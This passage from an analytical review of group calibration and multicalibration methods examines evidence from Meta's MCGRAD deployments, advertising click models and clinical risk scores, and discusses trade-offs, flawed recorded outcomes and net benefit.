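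The other corrections use no demographic labels. FairCal, an earlier cluster method, sorts embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces and fits a curve in each. Brown and Russell use a single model that takes the similarity of the two embeddings and their midpoint as inputs, so the correction can change gradually from one region of the embedding space to the next.

Such methods can calibrate groups that nobody has labelled because the inputs may reveal group membership. Let $X$ be the inputs to the correction and $p(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ the true match probability given those inputs. If $X$ determines a pair's group $G$, then

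$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid p(X),G]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\mid p(X),G\,\bigr]=p(X).$$

Among pairs with a predicted probability of 0.7, those in any such group match 70% of the time, because each prediction already takes the pair's group into account. MCGRAD relies on the same principle when it takes features instead of a list of groups. However, the equation holds for the true probabilities, which a fitted model only approximates. Combining two embeddings into a midpoint can also lose information about the group.

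On RFW, learned clusters did better than known groups with R100 (0.659 against 0.638) but worse with AdaFace (0.718 against 0.742), so the evidence does not favour learned clusters in general. Clusters can capture differences that demographic labels miss, which may explain the R100 result.

The neural-network version shows that a correction can do harm when it has too much capacity for its data. It has 527,361 parameters, and on LFW it trained on about 5,400 pairs at a time, or one pair for every 98 parameters. With R100, the share of accepted matches fell by 0.7 percentage points on BFW, 1.0 on RFW and 18 on LFW, so the drop was larger on datasets with less data. With AdaFace on LFW, the share fell from 0.887 to 0.470. Brown and Russell trained this version for a fixed five passes through the data. A check on held-out pairs, like the one in MCGRAD, could have restored the original scores,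 but only if the measure it used also showed the damage.

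## Results from deployed systems

Meta has applied MCGRAD to 147 models that serve live traffic on two of its machine-learning platforms, and most of them improved. But on the larger platform the median gain in PR-AUC was only 0.32%, and a tenth of the models lost 2.07% or more. The published figures do not include calibration within any group, so they are better evidence of how running a multicalibration algorithm affects overall performance than of how achieving group calibration affects it.

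### Live tests on Looper

Looper trains models automatically, tests each new version against the current one on live users, and promotes the new version if it does significantly better on a chosen measure. Tax and colleagues used it to test MCGRAD on 27 models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The current versions were all boosted decision trees with Platt scaling. The MCGRAD versions did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models and replaced the current ones, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. PR-AUC also rose for 24 models and was neutral for the other three.

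Meta does not keep the data indefinitely, so exact figures exist only for four of the most recent deployments.

| Model | PR-AUC, Platt scaling | PR-AUC, MCGRAD | Brier score, Platt scaling | Brier score, MCGRAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5295 | 0.6565 | not available | not available |
| 2 | 0.1824 | 0.2433 | 0.0117 | 0.0116 |
| 3 | 0.2161 | 0.2300 | 0.0642 | 0.0632 |
| 4 | 0.6268 | 0.6354 | 0.0394 | 0.0365 |

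Since Platt scaling does not change the ranking, MCGRAD must have raised PR-AUC by reordering cases. This was a harder test than the public benchmark because the base models were boosted trees rather than logistic regression. But the tests did not include a base model trained further on the cases that MCGRAD used, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

For the second model, PR-AUC rose by a third while the Brier score barely changed. This can happen when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of people have a score of 0.2, everyone else has a score of about 0.008, and all the scores are calibrated. Suppose also that the top 2% consists of two equal-sized groups with outcome rates of 0.3 and 0.1. Giving each group its own rate as a score raises average precision from 0.075 to 0.100, also by a third, but lowers the Brier score by less than 2%. The fourth model had the opposite pattern. Its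 Brier score fell by 7% and its PR-AUC rose by only 1.4%, which suggests that MCGRAD mainly improved the probabilities.

In a live test, unlike an offline one, a model's decisions can influence the outcome, so the two versions can end up with different base rates. PR-AUC rises with the base rate even if the ranking is no better. The published figures do not include the base rates.

### Evaluations on a second platform

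On the other platform, which Tax and colleagues call MLPlatform#2, engineers specify their own model, training data and test data. Whenever someone evaluated a model there, the platform also evaluated a copy corrected by MCGRAD. The models were in production, but the platform made these comparisons on test sets rather than on live users.

In the first period, log loss improved for 88.7% of 120 models, PR-AUC for 76.7%, AUROC for 80.2% and ECE for 86%. In the second period, log loss improved for 80.3% of 65 models, PR-AUC for 75.4%, AUROC for 79.3% and ECE for 86%. The total of 147 models is the sum of the 27 on Looper and the 120 from the first period, so the second period probably included many of the same models.

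The next table lists the changes in each measure from best to worst. Negative changes are improvements for log loss and ECE, and positive changes are improvements for PR-AUC and AUROC.

| Period | Percentile, from the best | Log loss | PR-AUC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10th | −26.50% | +3.58% | +3.15% | −93.88% |
| First | 25th | −10.35% | +0.93% | +0.52% | −87.45% |
| First | 50th | −1.39% | +0.32% | +0.17% | −53.83% |
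| First | 75th | −0.51% | 0.00% | +0.03% | −14.54% |
| First | 90th | +0.02% | −2.07% | −0.20% | +7.56% |
| Second | 10th | −16.34% | +6.31% | +1.97% | −90.84% |
| Second | 25th | −3.43% | +1.92% | +1.10% | −83.07% |
| Second | 50th | −0.86% | +0.06% | +0.16% | −58.19% |
| Second | 75th | −0.11% | −0.95% | 0.0% | −21.96% |
| Second | 90th | +1.75% | −4.85% | −0.39% | +26.23% |

The comparison on this platform was with uncalibrated models, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have achieved much of the improvement in log loss and ECE, especially for the tenth of models whose log loss fell by more than a quarter. The changes in PR-AUC and AUROC are more informative because Platt scaling could not have produced them. The typical model improved only slightly on these two metrics, and its PR-AUC gain was far below the average of about 8% on the public benchmark. One would expect this difference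 if most of the benchmark gain came from the weakness of its base model.

One of the percentiles conflicts with the stated share of models that improved. If PR-AUC improved for 75.4% of models in the second period, the model three-quarters of the way down a list ranked from best to worst should show a gain, but the table shows a loss of 0.95%. Counting unchanged models as improved would not resolve the conflict, since this model got worse. Both figures can be right only if the percentile was interpolated between two neighbouring models with sharply different results. Going by the table alone, PR-AUC improved for between half and three-quarters of the models.

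Some of the shares also do not correspond to a whole number of models (88.7% of 120 is 106.4), possibly because some measures were missing for some models. In the second period, 80.3% and 75.4% would correspond to 49 and 46 models out of 61.

Tax and colleagues write that, because of early stopping, most models that did not improve did not get worse either. The first period's percentiles do not fit this claim well. Log loss failed to improve for 11.3% of models, and it rose by at least 0.02% for about 10% of models. ECE failed to improve for 14% of models, and it rose by at least 7.56% for about 10%. On both measures, most of the models that did not improve got worse, although the harm to log loss may often have been tiny.

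### How early stopping affects the evidence

MCGRAD keeps a round of corrections only if it lowers log loss on validation cases. If the first round fails this check, the algorithm returns the original model, which counts as unharmed even if it is still miscalibrated for some group. A low rate of harm can therefore mean that group calibration rarely hurts overall performance, or that the algorithm often made no correction. The production results don't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include how many models came back unchanged or how much the multicalibration error fell for the others.

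The check can also work against small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of cases and has a score of 0.3 but a true rate of 0.5. Correcting the score lowers the group's average log loss by 0.087, but the whole population's by only 0.0009. If the same round of trees adds 0.001 through overfitting elsewhere, MCGRAD discards the whole round, including the group's correction. It can also accept a round that makes one group's scores worse if other groups gain more. Detecting either problem would require results for each protected group, and Meta's results are for whole populations.

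The default settings were also chosen to protect overall performance. Tax and colleagues found that engineers regarded tuning as a burden and doubted that settings tuned once would still work when the model was retrained. The researchers therefore tried a grid of settings on 35 internal datasets. They chose the settings with the lowest average multicalibration error among those that did not worsen log loss or PR-AUC on any dataset.

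The absence of harm on those 35 datasets therefore results from how the settings were selected and is not evidence that they are safe elsewhere. Even if the settings had been chosen in advance, finding no harm on 35 datasets would be compatible with harm on up to 8% of similar datasets, at the 95% confidence level. On the second platform, the same defaults lowered PR-AUC by at least 2.07% for a tenth of the models. It is also unclear whether any of the 35 datasets belonged to models in the production results. Any overlap would make those results look better than they should.

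All this evidence comes from the developers of MCGRAD, but Looper's automatic launch rule left them little room for judgement, and they published the losses as well as the gains.

### When new cases differ from past ones

Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse on the second platform and traced most of the failures to mistakes in the data. In some cases, the training and test sets clearly came from different populations. In others, engineers had weighted the training cases but not the test cases. Early stopping cannot catch such problems, because the algorithm takes its validation cases from the same data as its training cases. A team could reasonably discount these failures when judging the method, but it will probably make similar mistakes itself.

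Changes over time can have the same effect even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a team lowers a cell's score from 0.3 to 0.1 to match its past rate. If the rate then rises to 0.25, the corrected score is off by 15 percentage points, while the original would have been off by only 5. The correction still helps if the new rate stays below 0.2. Changes in group sizes don't cause this problem as long as the rate in each cell stays the same. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration protects against only some kinds of change, and that MCGRAD can make predictions worse after others.

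Scores can also lose their calibration within a single system. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) examines a search-advertising platform that scores ads for relevance, filters them, and then runs an auction among the rest. In two regions, the scores had calibration errors of 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points when the model assigned them. Among the ads that reached the auction, the same scores were 7.3 and 7.8 points too high on average. The main reason was that ads with a given score were less often relevant after filtering than before. Recalibrating just before the auction reduced the calibration error there by 60% and 71% in a live test. That correction was for all ads together, but a group-calibrated model could also lose its calibration if the filter affects groups differently. Teams should therefore check calibration on the cases the system finally acts on.

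### Calibration by device, country and advertising source

Online shops and advertising platforms often calibrate click predictions separately for each value of a field, such as the user's device. These groups are rarely protected ones, but the statistical problem is the same. Most of the studies that report both calibration and ranking figures use logged data from commercial systems rather than live tests. LinkedIn's work by Durfee and colleagues on calibrating parts of the data separately used only public datasets, so it is not evidence from deployment.

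*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) used 200 million search listings from the online marketplace Allegro, with four device types as the groups. The base model had learned only to order the items within a listing, so its scores were not probabilities. To correct this, a small neural network converts each score into a click probability, using the score and the context of the search, such as the device and search phrase. The network receives no item features, and a penalty during training keeps the probability rising with the score. Items in the same listing therefore stay in order, but the order of items from different listings can change.

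The next table compares it with Platt scaling and two other methods for calibrating by field, ConfCalib and DESC. The calibration error is the average ECE across devices, weighted by each device's share of the data. NDCG measures the order of items within listings and is higher when clicked items are nearer the top.

| Correction | NDCG | AUROC | Log loss | Calibration error by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
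| Platt scaling | 0.5082 | 0.5671 | 0.2970 | 0.0277 |
| ConfCalib | 0.5082 | 0.6142 | 0.2943 | 0.0132 |
| DESC | 0.5067 | 0.6225 | 0.2916 | 0.0025 |
| Context network | 0.5082 | 0.6350 | 0.2896 | 0.0021 |

The context network improved log loss and AUROC without changing NDCG. If each listing is treated as a group, this matches the theory that separate corrections improve comparisons between groups and preserve the order within them. The result does not show how much calibration by device contributed, because the network also used the search phrase and other information. DESC lowered NDCG slightly, which AUROC alone would not have shown.

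A method designed to calibrate groups can also seriously harm overall performance. Bajger and colleagues tested ConfCalib on public data from the shopping site AliExpress, with four countries as the groups. Its log loss was 0.387, compared with 0.304 for Platt scaling, and its AUROC was 0.588, compared with 0.647. Its calibration error by country was also much higher, at 0.075 compared with 0.006. The researchers had to rebuild ConfCalib from its published description, so their version may not perform as well as the original.

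*MCNet* (2025) tests a similar order-preserving network on the AliExpress data and on nine days of data from Huawei's advertising system, where the groups are three advertising sources. Only one of the network's two versions receives the group as an input. The field error is a relative calibration error measured by group.

| Prediction task | Field error, no correction | Field error, isotonic regression | Field error, network without groups | Field error, network with groups | AUROC, no correction | AUROC, network with groups |
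|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, clicks | 3.18% | 0.76% | 0.92% | 0.83% | 0.8758 | 0.8757 |
| Huawei, purchases and other conversions | 1.60% | 0.81% | 0.96% | 0.61% | 0.8500 | 0.8500 |
| AliExpress, clicks | 16.10% | 10.74% | 1.77% | 9.63% | 0.7216 | 0.7215 |
| AliExpress, conversions | 34.21% | 16.18% | 10.07% | 14.03% | 0.7892 | 0.7877 |

Calibrating with group information barely harmed ranking, lowering AUROC by at most 0.0015. But it was often unnecessary, since a correction that ignored groups had a lower field error on three of the four tasks. Most of the miscalibration was apparently common to all groups.

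*MCNet* also tests this more directly by adding a penalty for uneven calibration across countries. In the version without group information, the penalty reduced the spread between countries in the ratio of predicted to actual clicks on AliExpress from 3.56% to 2.93%. AUROC changed from 0.7214 to 0.7216, and the field error rose from 0.63% to 0.72%.

Adding a second network that takes all the features as input raised AUROC for the same task from 0.7215 to 0.7261, but it also raised the field error from 1.77% to 8.10%. The second network improved the ranking by adding predictive information, but it introduced miscalibration of its own. A higher AUROC after a correction therefore does not prove that calibration has improved.

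Small changes in overall loss can matter to a business. *MARCO* (2026) describes an advertising model that predicts conversions separately for different kinds of click intent. Offline, the model improved normalised entropy (log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate) by only 0.223%. In a live test with randomly assigned users, it raised conversions per click by 2.80%. Part of the reason for the difference is that the offline measure covers everyone who sees an ad, and few of them click. If 2% click, an error of 10 percentage points in the conversion rate after a click changes the overall prediction by only 0.2 points, which makes the squared error 2,500 times smaller than it is for the rate after a click. The new model changed the predictions as well as their calibration, so the live gain does not measure the value of calibration alone.

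## Evidence from clinical risk models

Clinical studies are closer to the original fairness concern than advertising data, because their groups differ in race, sex, age or income and doctors act on the scores. When researchers corrected medical scores for such groups, AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less, but the number of sick patients found at a fixed cut-off can change a lot. All of these results depend on whether the recorded outcomes are correct.

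### Heart and fracture scores in over a million patients

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test on the records of Clalit, an Israeli health fund. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, they applied an adapted version of HKRR to two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular risk and FRAX for the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

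Both scores were well calibrated overall, but not within many of the groups. The researchers measured calibration-in-the-large, the observed odds of the outcome divided by the predicted odds, which should be 1. An earlier abstract of the study, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), gives the range of this ratio across the groups, excluding the highest and lowest fifth.

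| Score | Patients | Range before | Range after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 1,021,041 | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 | +0.12% |
| Fracture | 1,116,324 | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 | +0.31% |

If the error is the same at every score, a ratio of 1.49 means that people with a cardiovascular score of 7% have a real risk of about 10%. At a ratio of 0.81, people with a score of 12% have about the same risk. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 10% would miss some people in the first group whose real risk is above 10%, and treat some people in the second group too early. In the final paper, the correction reduced the variance of the ratio across groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

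The Brier score changes little when such errors are corrected. Raising a group's predicted risk from 7% to its true 10% lowers the group's Brier score by only about 1%, even though it moves everyone in the group up to the treatment threshold.

The size of the data also made harm unlikely. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* that each group had at least 5,000 people, and that the researchers fitted the correction on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. At a true risk of 10%, an estimate from 3,500 people has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, far less than the 3-point error in the example. Tseng and colleagues also list a calibration slope of 0.876 for the corrected cardiovascular score. This slope is the *b* of Platt scaling, and a value below 1 means that the scores were too extreme, even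 though the groups' averages were nearly right.

Barda and colleagues tested the correction only on people from the same health fund. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested it on populations that differed from the original in place and time or in migration history. The correction still reduced the average error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. These reductions are smaller than in the first study, but the models also differed, so the change of population may not fully explain the difference.

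A simpler option is to fit a separate Platt-type correction in each population. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) did this for four diabetes scores in two African cohorts and a Swedish one. Average predictions and calibration slopes came close to their ideal values in every cohort, but a correction with two free parameters more or less guarantees this on the data used to fit it. The remaining gap between predicted and observed risk is more informative, because two parameters can't correct a curve that has the wrong shape. For the Finnish score FINDRISK, this gap averaged 0.5 percentage points in Sweden and 1.2 among African migrants, the lowest of the four scores in both cohorts, but in Soweto it was the largest.

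### Emergency admissions

Hospitals can prepare beds earlier if they can predict which emergency patients they will admit. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting these predictions for race, ethnicity and gender separately (marginal debiasing) with correcting them for combinations such as Asian men (intersectional debiasing). The study used 160,016 adult visits from MIMIC-IV, a public set of records from a Boston hospital, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

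They used two methods with different aims. The first was a multicalibration algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01, which skipped cells containing less than 0.1% of the patients. The second trained new models for high balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly) and a low false negative rate in the worst-off group. They repeated everything on 100 random splits of the data.

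Multicalibration reduced the average calibration error across the combined groups from 0.083 to 0.065 in adults and from 0.111 to 0.080 in children. Correcting the attributes separately reduced it only to 0.074 in adults and 0.086 in children. Overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the base model's, and PR-AUC did not fall.

The second method reduced the average false negative rate from 0.142 to 0.125 in adults and from 0.108 to 0.102 in children. At the children's hospital, however, PR-AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Precision was lower than the base model's only at very high cut-offs, where the model selects few patients. At cut-offs low enough to find more than half of all admissions, precision was nearly the same. One would expect this pattern from training for correct decisions at one threshold, which does not reward ranking the highest-scored patients well, so the fall is not evidence that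 calibration lowers PR-AUC.

The multicalibration result is limited because the remaining errors were far above the tolerance of 0.01. Chance can explain part of this in small groups. Native American men made up about 0.1% of adult visits, so each test set had only about 80 of their visits. But the error was still 0.089 for Black women, who accounted for many thousands of visits. The study therefore shows that a partial correction did not harm the ranking, but not whether full group calibration would. It also did not include ordinary recalibration, which might have removed some of the error without using race or gender.

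A fixed tolerance is more lenient towards groups with low admission rates. A 5-point error is a tenth of the true rate in a cell where 50% are admitted, but half of it where 10% are. La Cava, Lett and Wan, in *Fair Admission Risk Prediction with Proportional Multicalibration* (2023), therefore limit the relative error in every cell:

$$\frac{|\,\text{observed rate}-\text{average prediction}\,|}{\text{observed rate}}\le\alpha .$$

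They tested a post-processing algorithm for this on emergency admissions and found that it barely reduced classification performance. However, meeting the requirement takes more data where outcomes are rare. To get the standard error of an observed rate down to a tenth of the rate, a team needs 100 patients if the rate is 50%, but 1,900 if it is 5%.

### One correction for everyone in a deployed malnutrition model

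Some group errors disappear without any group-specific correction. Since 2020, five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used a model called MUST-Plus to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) found that MUST-Plus overestimated the risk of malnutrition for every group, and more for women than for men. They fitted a single Platt-type correction, which did not use race or gender, to about 49,600 patients from 2021 and 2022, and tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023.

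| Patients | Brier score before | Brier score after | Average calibration error before | Average calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| White | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Men | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The correction worked for all four groups because most of the error was common to them. The change in the women's Brier score was not statistically significant. Liou and colleagues rescaled the Brier scores, so only the direction of each change is useful. Predicting 23%, the share who were malnourished, for everyone would give an ordinary Brier score of 0.18, and a calibrated model cannot do worse.

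Accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients the model flags, fell from 0.75 to 0.35 overall and to 0.27 among women. Out of 100 patients, 23 of them malnourished, the old scores flagged about 17 malnourished patients and 20 others. The new scores flagged about 8 malnourished patients and 5 others.

The loss of sensitivity came from the cut-off. The hospitals had chosen cut-offs between 0.44 and 0.58 for scores that overstated risk. Based on the published intercept, an old score of 0.5 corresponded to a real risk of about 24%, so keeping the cut-off at 0.5 after the correction roughly doubled the risk required for a visit. AUROC could not have revealed this because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, it describes an ideally calibrated version of the model.

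### Net benefit

Whether the new scores are better depends on how bad it is to miss a malnourished patient. Net benefit builds this judgement into the measure. Suppose a doctor thinks a visit is worthwhile at any risk above $t$. At exactly $t$ the expected gain and the expected waste balance, so one false positive must cost $t/(1-t)$ times what one true positive is worth. Among $N$ patients, the net benefit is

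$$\text{NB}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{TP}-\frac{t}{1-t}\,\text{FP}\right),$$

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The doctor who considered a missed ovarian cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm was using the same weighting, with $t$ at 10%.

The table shows the formula's results for the malnutrition model, assuming every hospital uses a cut-off of 0.5. The values are per 100 patients, and finding one malnourished patient counts as 1.

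| Risk at which a visit is worthwhile | Old scores, cut-off 0.5 | New scores, cut-off 0.5 | New scores, cut-off 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.6 | 2.7 | −2.6 |
| 24% | 11.1 | 6.4 | 11.1 |

If dietitians' time is so scarce that only a 50% risk justifies a visit, the old scores did more harm than good, and correcting them fixed this. If a 24% risk is enough to justify one, correcting the scores without moving the cut-off removed over 40% of the benefit. Correcting the scores and moving the cut-off selects the same patients as before and gives the hospital accurate probabilities.

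Net benefit in this form is unsuitable for comparing groups, because a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it hurts a group with more disease more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the group's health before treatment:

$$\text{sNB}=1-\pi+\lambda\,\text{NB},$$

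where $\pi$ is the group's base rate and $\lambda$ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. The population's value is the average of the groups' values, weighted by size. Without a limit on resources, a hospital can therefore use the best model for each group and maximise the total at the same time.

A limit on how many people can be scanned can create a trade-off between the overall result and the result for one group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated lung cancer screening with scans for at most 3% of people, and compared cut-offs that favoured the most deprived fifth of the population to different degrees. The choice of cut-offs changed the overall result by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, and the result for the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2. In this simulation, favouring the most deprived fifth therefore had little effect on the overall result.

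### Race as a model input

Adding a patient's race to a model's inputs means training a new model, which is different from recalibration, but it can shift a group's scores in a similar way, and its effects can be just as hard to see in pooled measures. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two neural networks on MIMIC-IV emergency visits, identical except that one received race as an input. They matched the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the training 50 times.

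Adding race to the model left accuracy unchanged at 0.7675 on 112,864 validation visits and raised AUROC from 0.8381 to 0.8388. But sensitivity fell from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients.

| Patients | Admissions correctly predicted | False alarms | Accuracy without race | Accuracy with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +210 | +307 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
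| Black | −735 | −774 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Hispanic | −234 | −309 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Asian | −55 | −41 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Other | −69 | −62 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| All | −883 | −879 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

Pooled accuracy stayed the same because the model missed 883 more admissions and raised 879 fewer false alarms. Accuracy by group doesn't reveal the change either, and rose slightly for Black and Hispanic patients. Only sensitivity and specificity within each group show that the model had become less likely to predict admission for these patients. Its average predicted risk fell by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and rose by 1.9 for White patients. The average drop of about three points moved a tenth of the admitted Black patients below the cut-off, so many of them must have been close to it.

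Lower sensitivity alone does not prove that the second model is worse for Black patients. If a missed admission and a false alarm are equally bad, the second model has a slightly higher net benefit for these patients, at 7.1 per 100 visits compared with 7.0 for the first. If a missed admission is three times as bad, the second model has a lower net benefit at the same cut-off, at 10.5 compared with 12.4. But a hospital that weighs the errors this way should use a cut-off of 25% with either model, and the published rates do not cover that cut-off.

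Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the opposite effect in data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a British research database. They predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes over five years, with a prevention programme offered at a risk of 15%. The model without ethnicity understated the risk for Asian and Black people. Including ethnicity raised the subgroup net benefit for Asian people by 32 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 49) without reducing it for white people. Giving the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between Asian and white people, but it did so by making both groups worse off.

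Including ethnicity in the British model raised the scores of groups with more diabetes, so more of their members received help, whereas including race in the Boston model lowered the scores of groups that the hospital had admitted less often. The British model predicts new cases of diabetes, which are mainly facts about the patient, while the Boston model predicts admissions, which are decisions that someone made about the patient. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to auditing a model than to making predictions, while Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend testing whether including it narrows health inequalities. Both positions are reasonable for the outcome each team studied.

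### Penalties for other kinds of unfairness

Some of the clinical evidence that fairness requirements lower performance concerns requirements other than calibration. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from three American databases, the largest with over eight million patients. During training, they penalised the networks for differences between groups in the distribution of scores, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, at ten penalty strengths.

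The penalties worsened several measures within nearly every group, including AUROC, average precision and log loss. When Pfohl and colleagues made the distribution of readmission scores almost the same for all age groups, AUROC and average precision fell considerably in every group. This is expected because readmission rates differ by age, and a model can make the score distributions similar only by ignoring information or distorting its scores.

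The models without penalties were already close to group calibration. For readmission at Stanford's hospitals, the average prediction was within one percentage point of the observed rate in all five racial and ethnic groups. But AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for the group labelled "other". Further calibration would do almost nothing for Black patients, because the problem is how poorly the scores separate high from low risk in that group.

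### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these studies compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose 30% of patients in each of two equal-sized groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B. The records then show rates of 27% for A and 18% for B. A base model that uses no patient information predicts the pooled rate of 22.5% for everyone, and group calibration changes this to 27% for A and 18% for B.

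| Measure | Recorded disease, before | Recorded disease, after | Actual disease, before | Actual disease, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.533 | 0.527 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Brier score | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.218 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| PR-AUC | 0.225 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Worst-group calibration error | 0.045 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.120 |

The correction improves every measure when predictions are compared with the records, but when they are compared with actual disease, the probabilities are less accurate and the ranking is no better. If the hospital offers a scan to patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%, everyone in group B loses the scan after the correction, even though doctors already miss more cases in that group. More data would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the wrong rates.

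In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so the algorithm was close to group-calibrated for the outcome it predicted. But the Black patients were sicker, because less money was spent on Black patients with the same level of illness.

Emergency admissions have the same weakness. Licoppe and colleagues acknowledge that past admissions may reflect doctors' biases, differences in insurance or patients' refusals. The recorded rates also depend on which visits researchers keep. In Lett and colleagues' data, the hospital admitted 14% of Black patients and 39% of White patients. In Licoppe and colleagues' data, from the same hospital and years, it admitted 29% and 43%. A group-calibrated model trained on the first dataset would give Black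 patients about half the average score of one trained on the second, though both could get excellent results on their own test data.

A deployed model can also affect the data used to evaluate it. Mount Sinai's dietitians used the malnutrition scores to decide whom to examine first, and Liou and colleagues could include only patients the dietitians had examined. If the model wrongly gave some patients low scores and nobody examined them, the calibration figures omit those errors.

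*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why it is miscalibrated. Its main example is the Framingham score for heart disease, developed in a mostly white population. The score overstated the risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and for Native American women, and understated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases researchers adjusted the score to local averages without discussing the causes. A calibration curve looks the same whether a group has less heart disease or doctors diagnose less of the disease it has. Lowering the group's scores is right in the first case but makes the neglect worse in the second.

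*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states the necessary assumption that accurate prediction from historical data is consistent with the fairness goal for every group. Checking this requires information from outside the record. For example, before recalibrating, a hospital could have dietitians examine a random sample of patients from each group and compare the malnutrition rates they find with the recorded ones.
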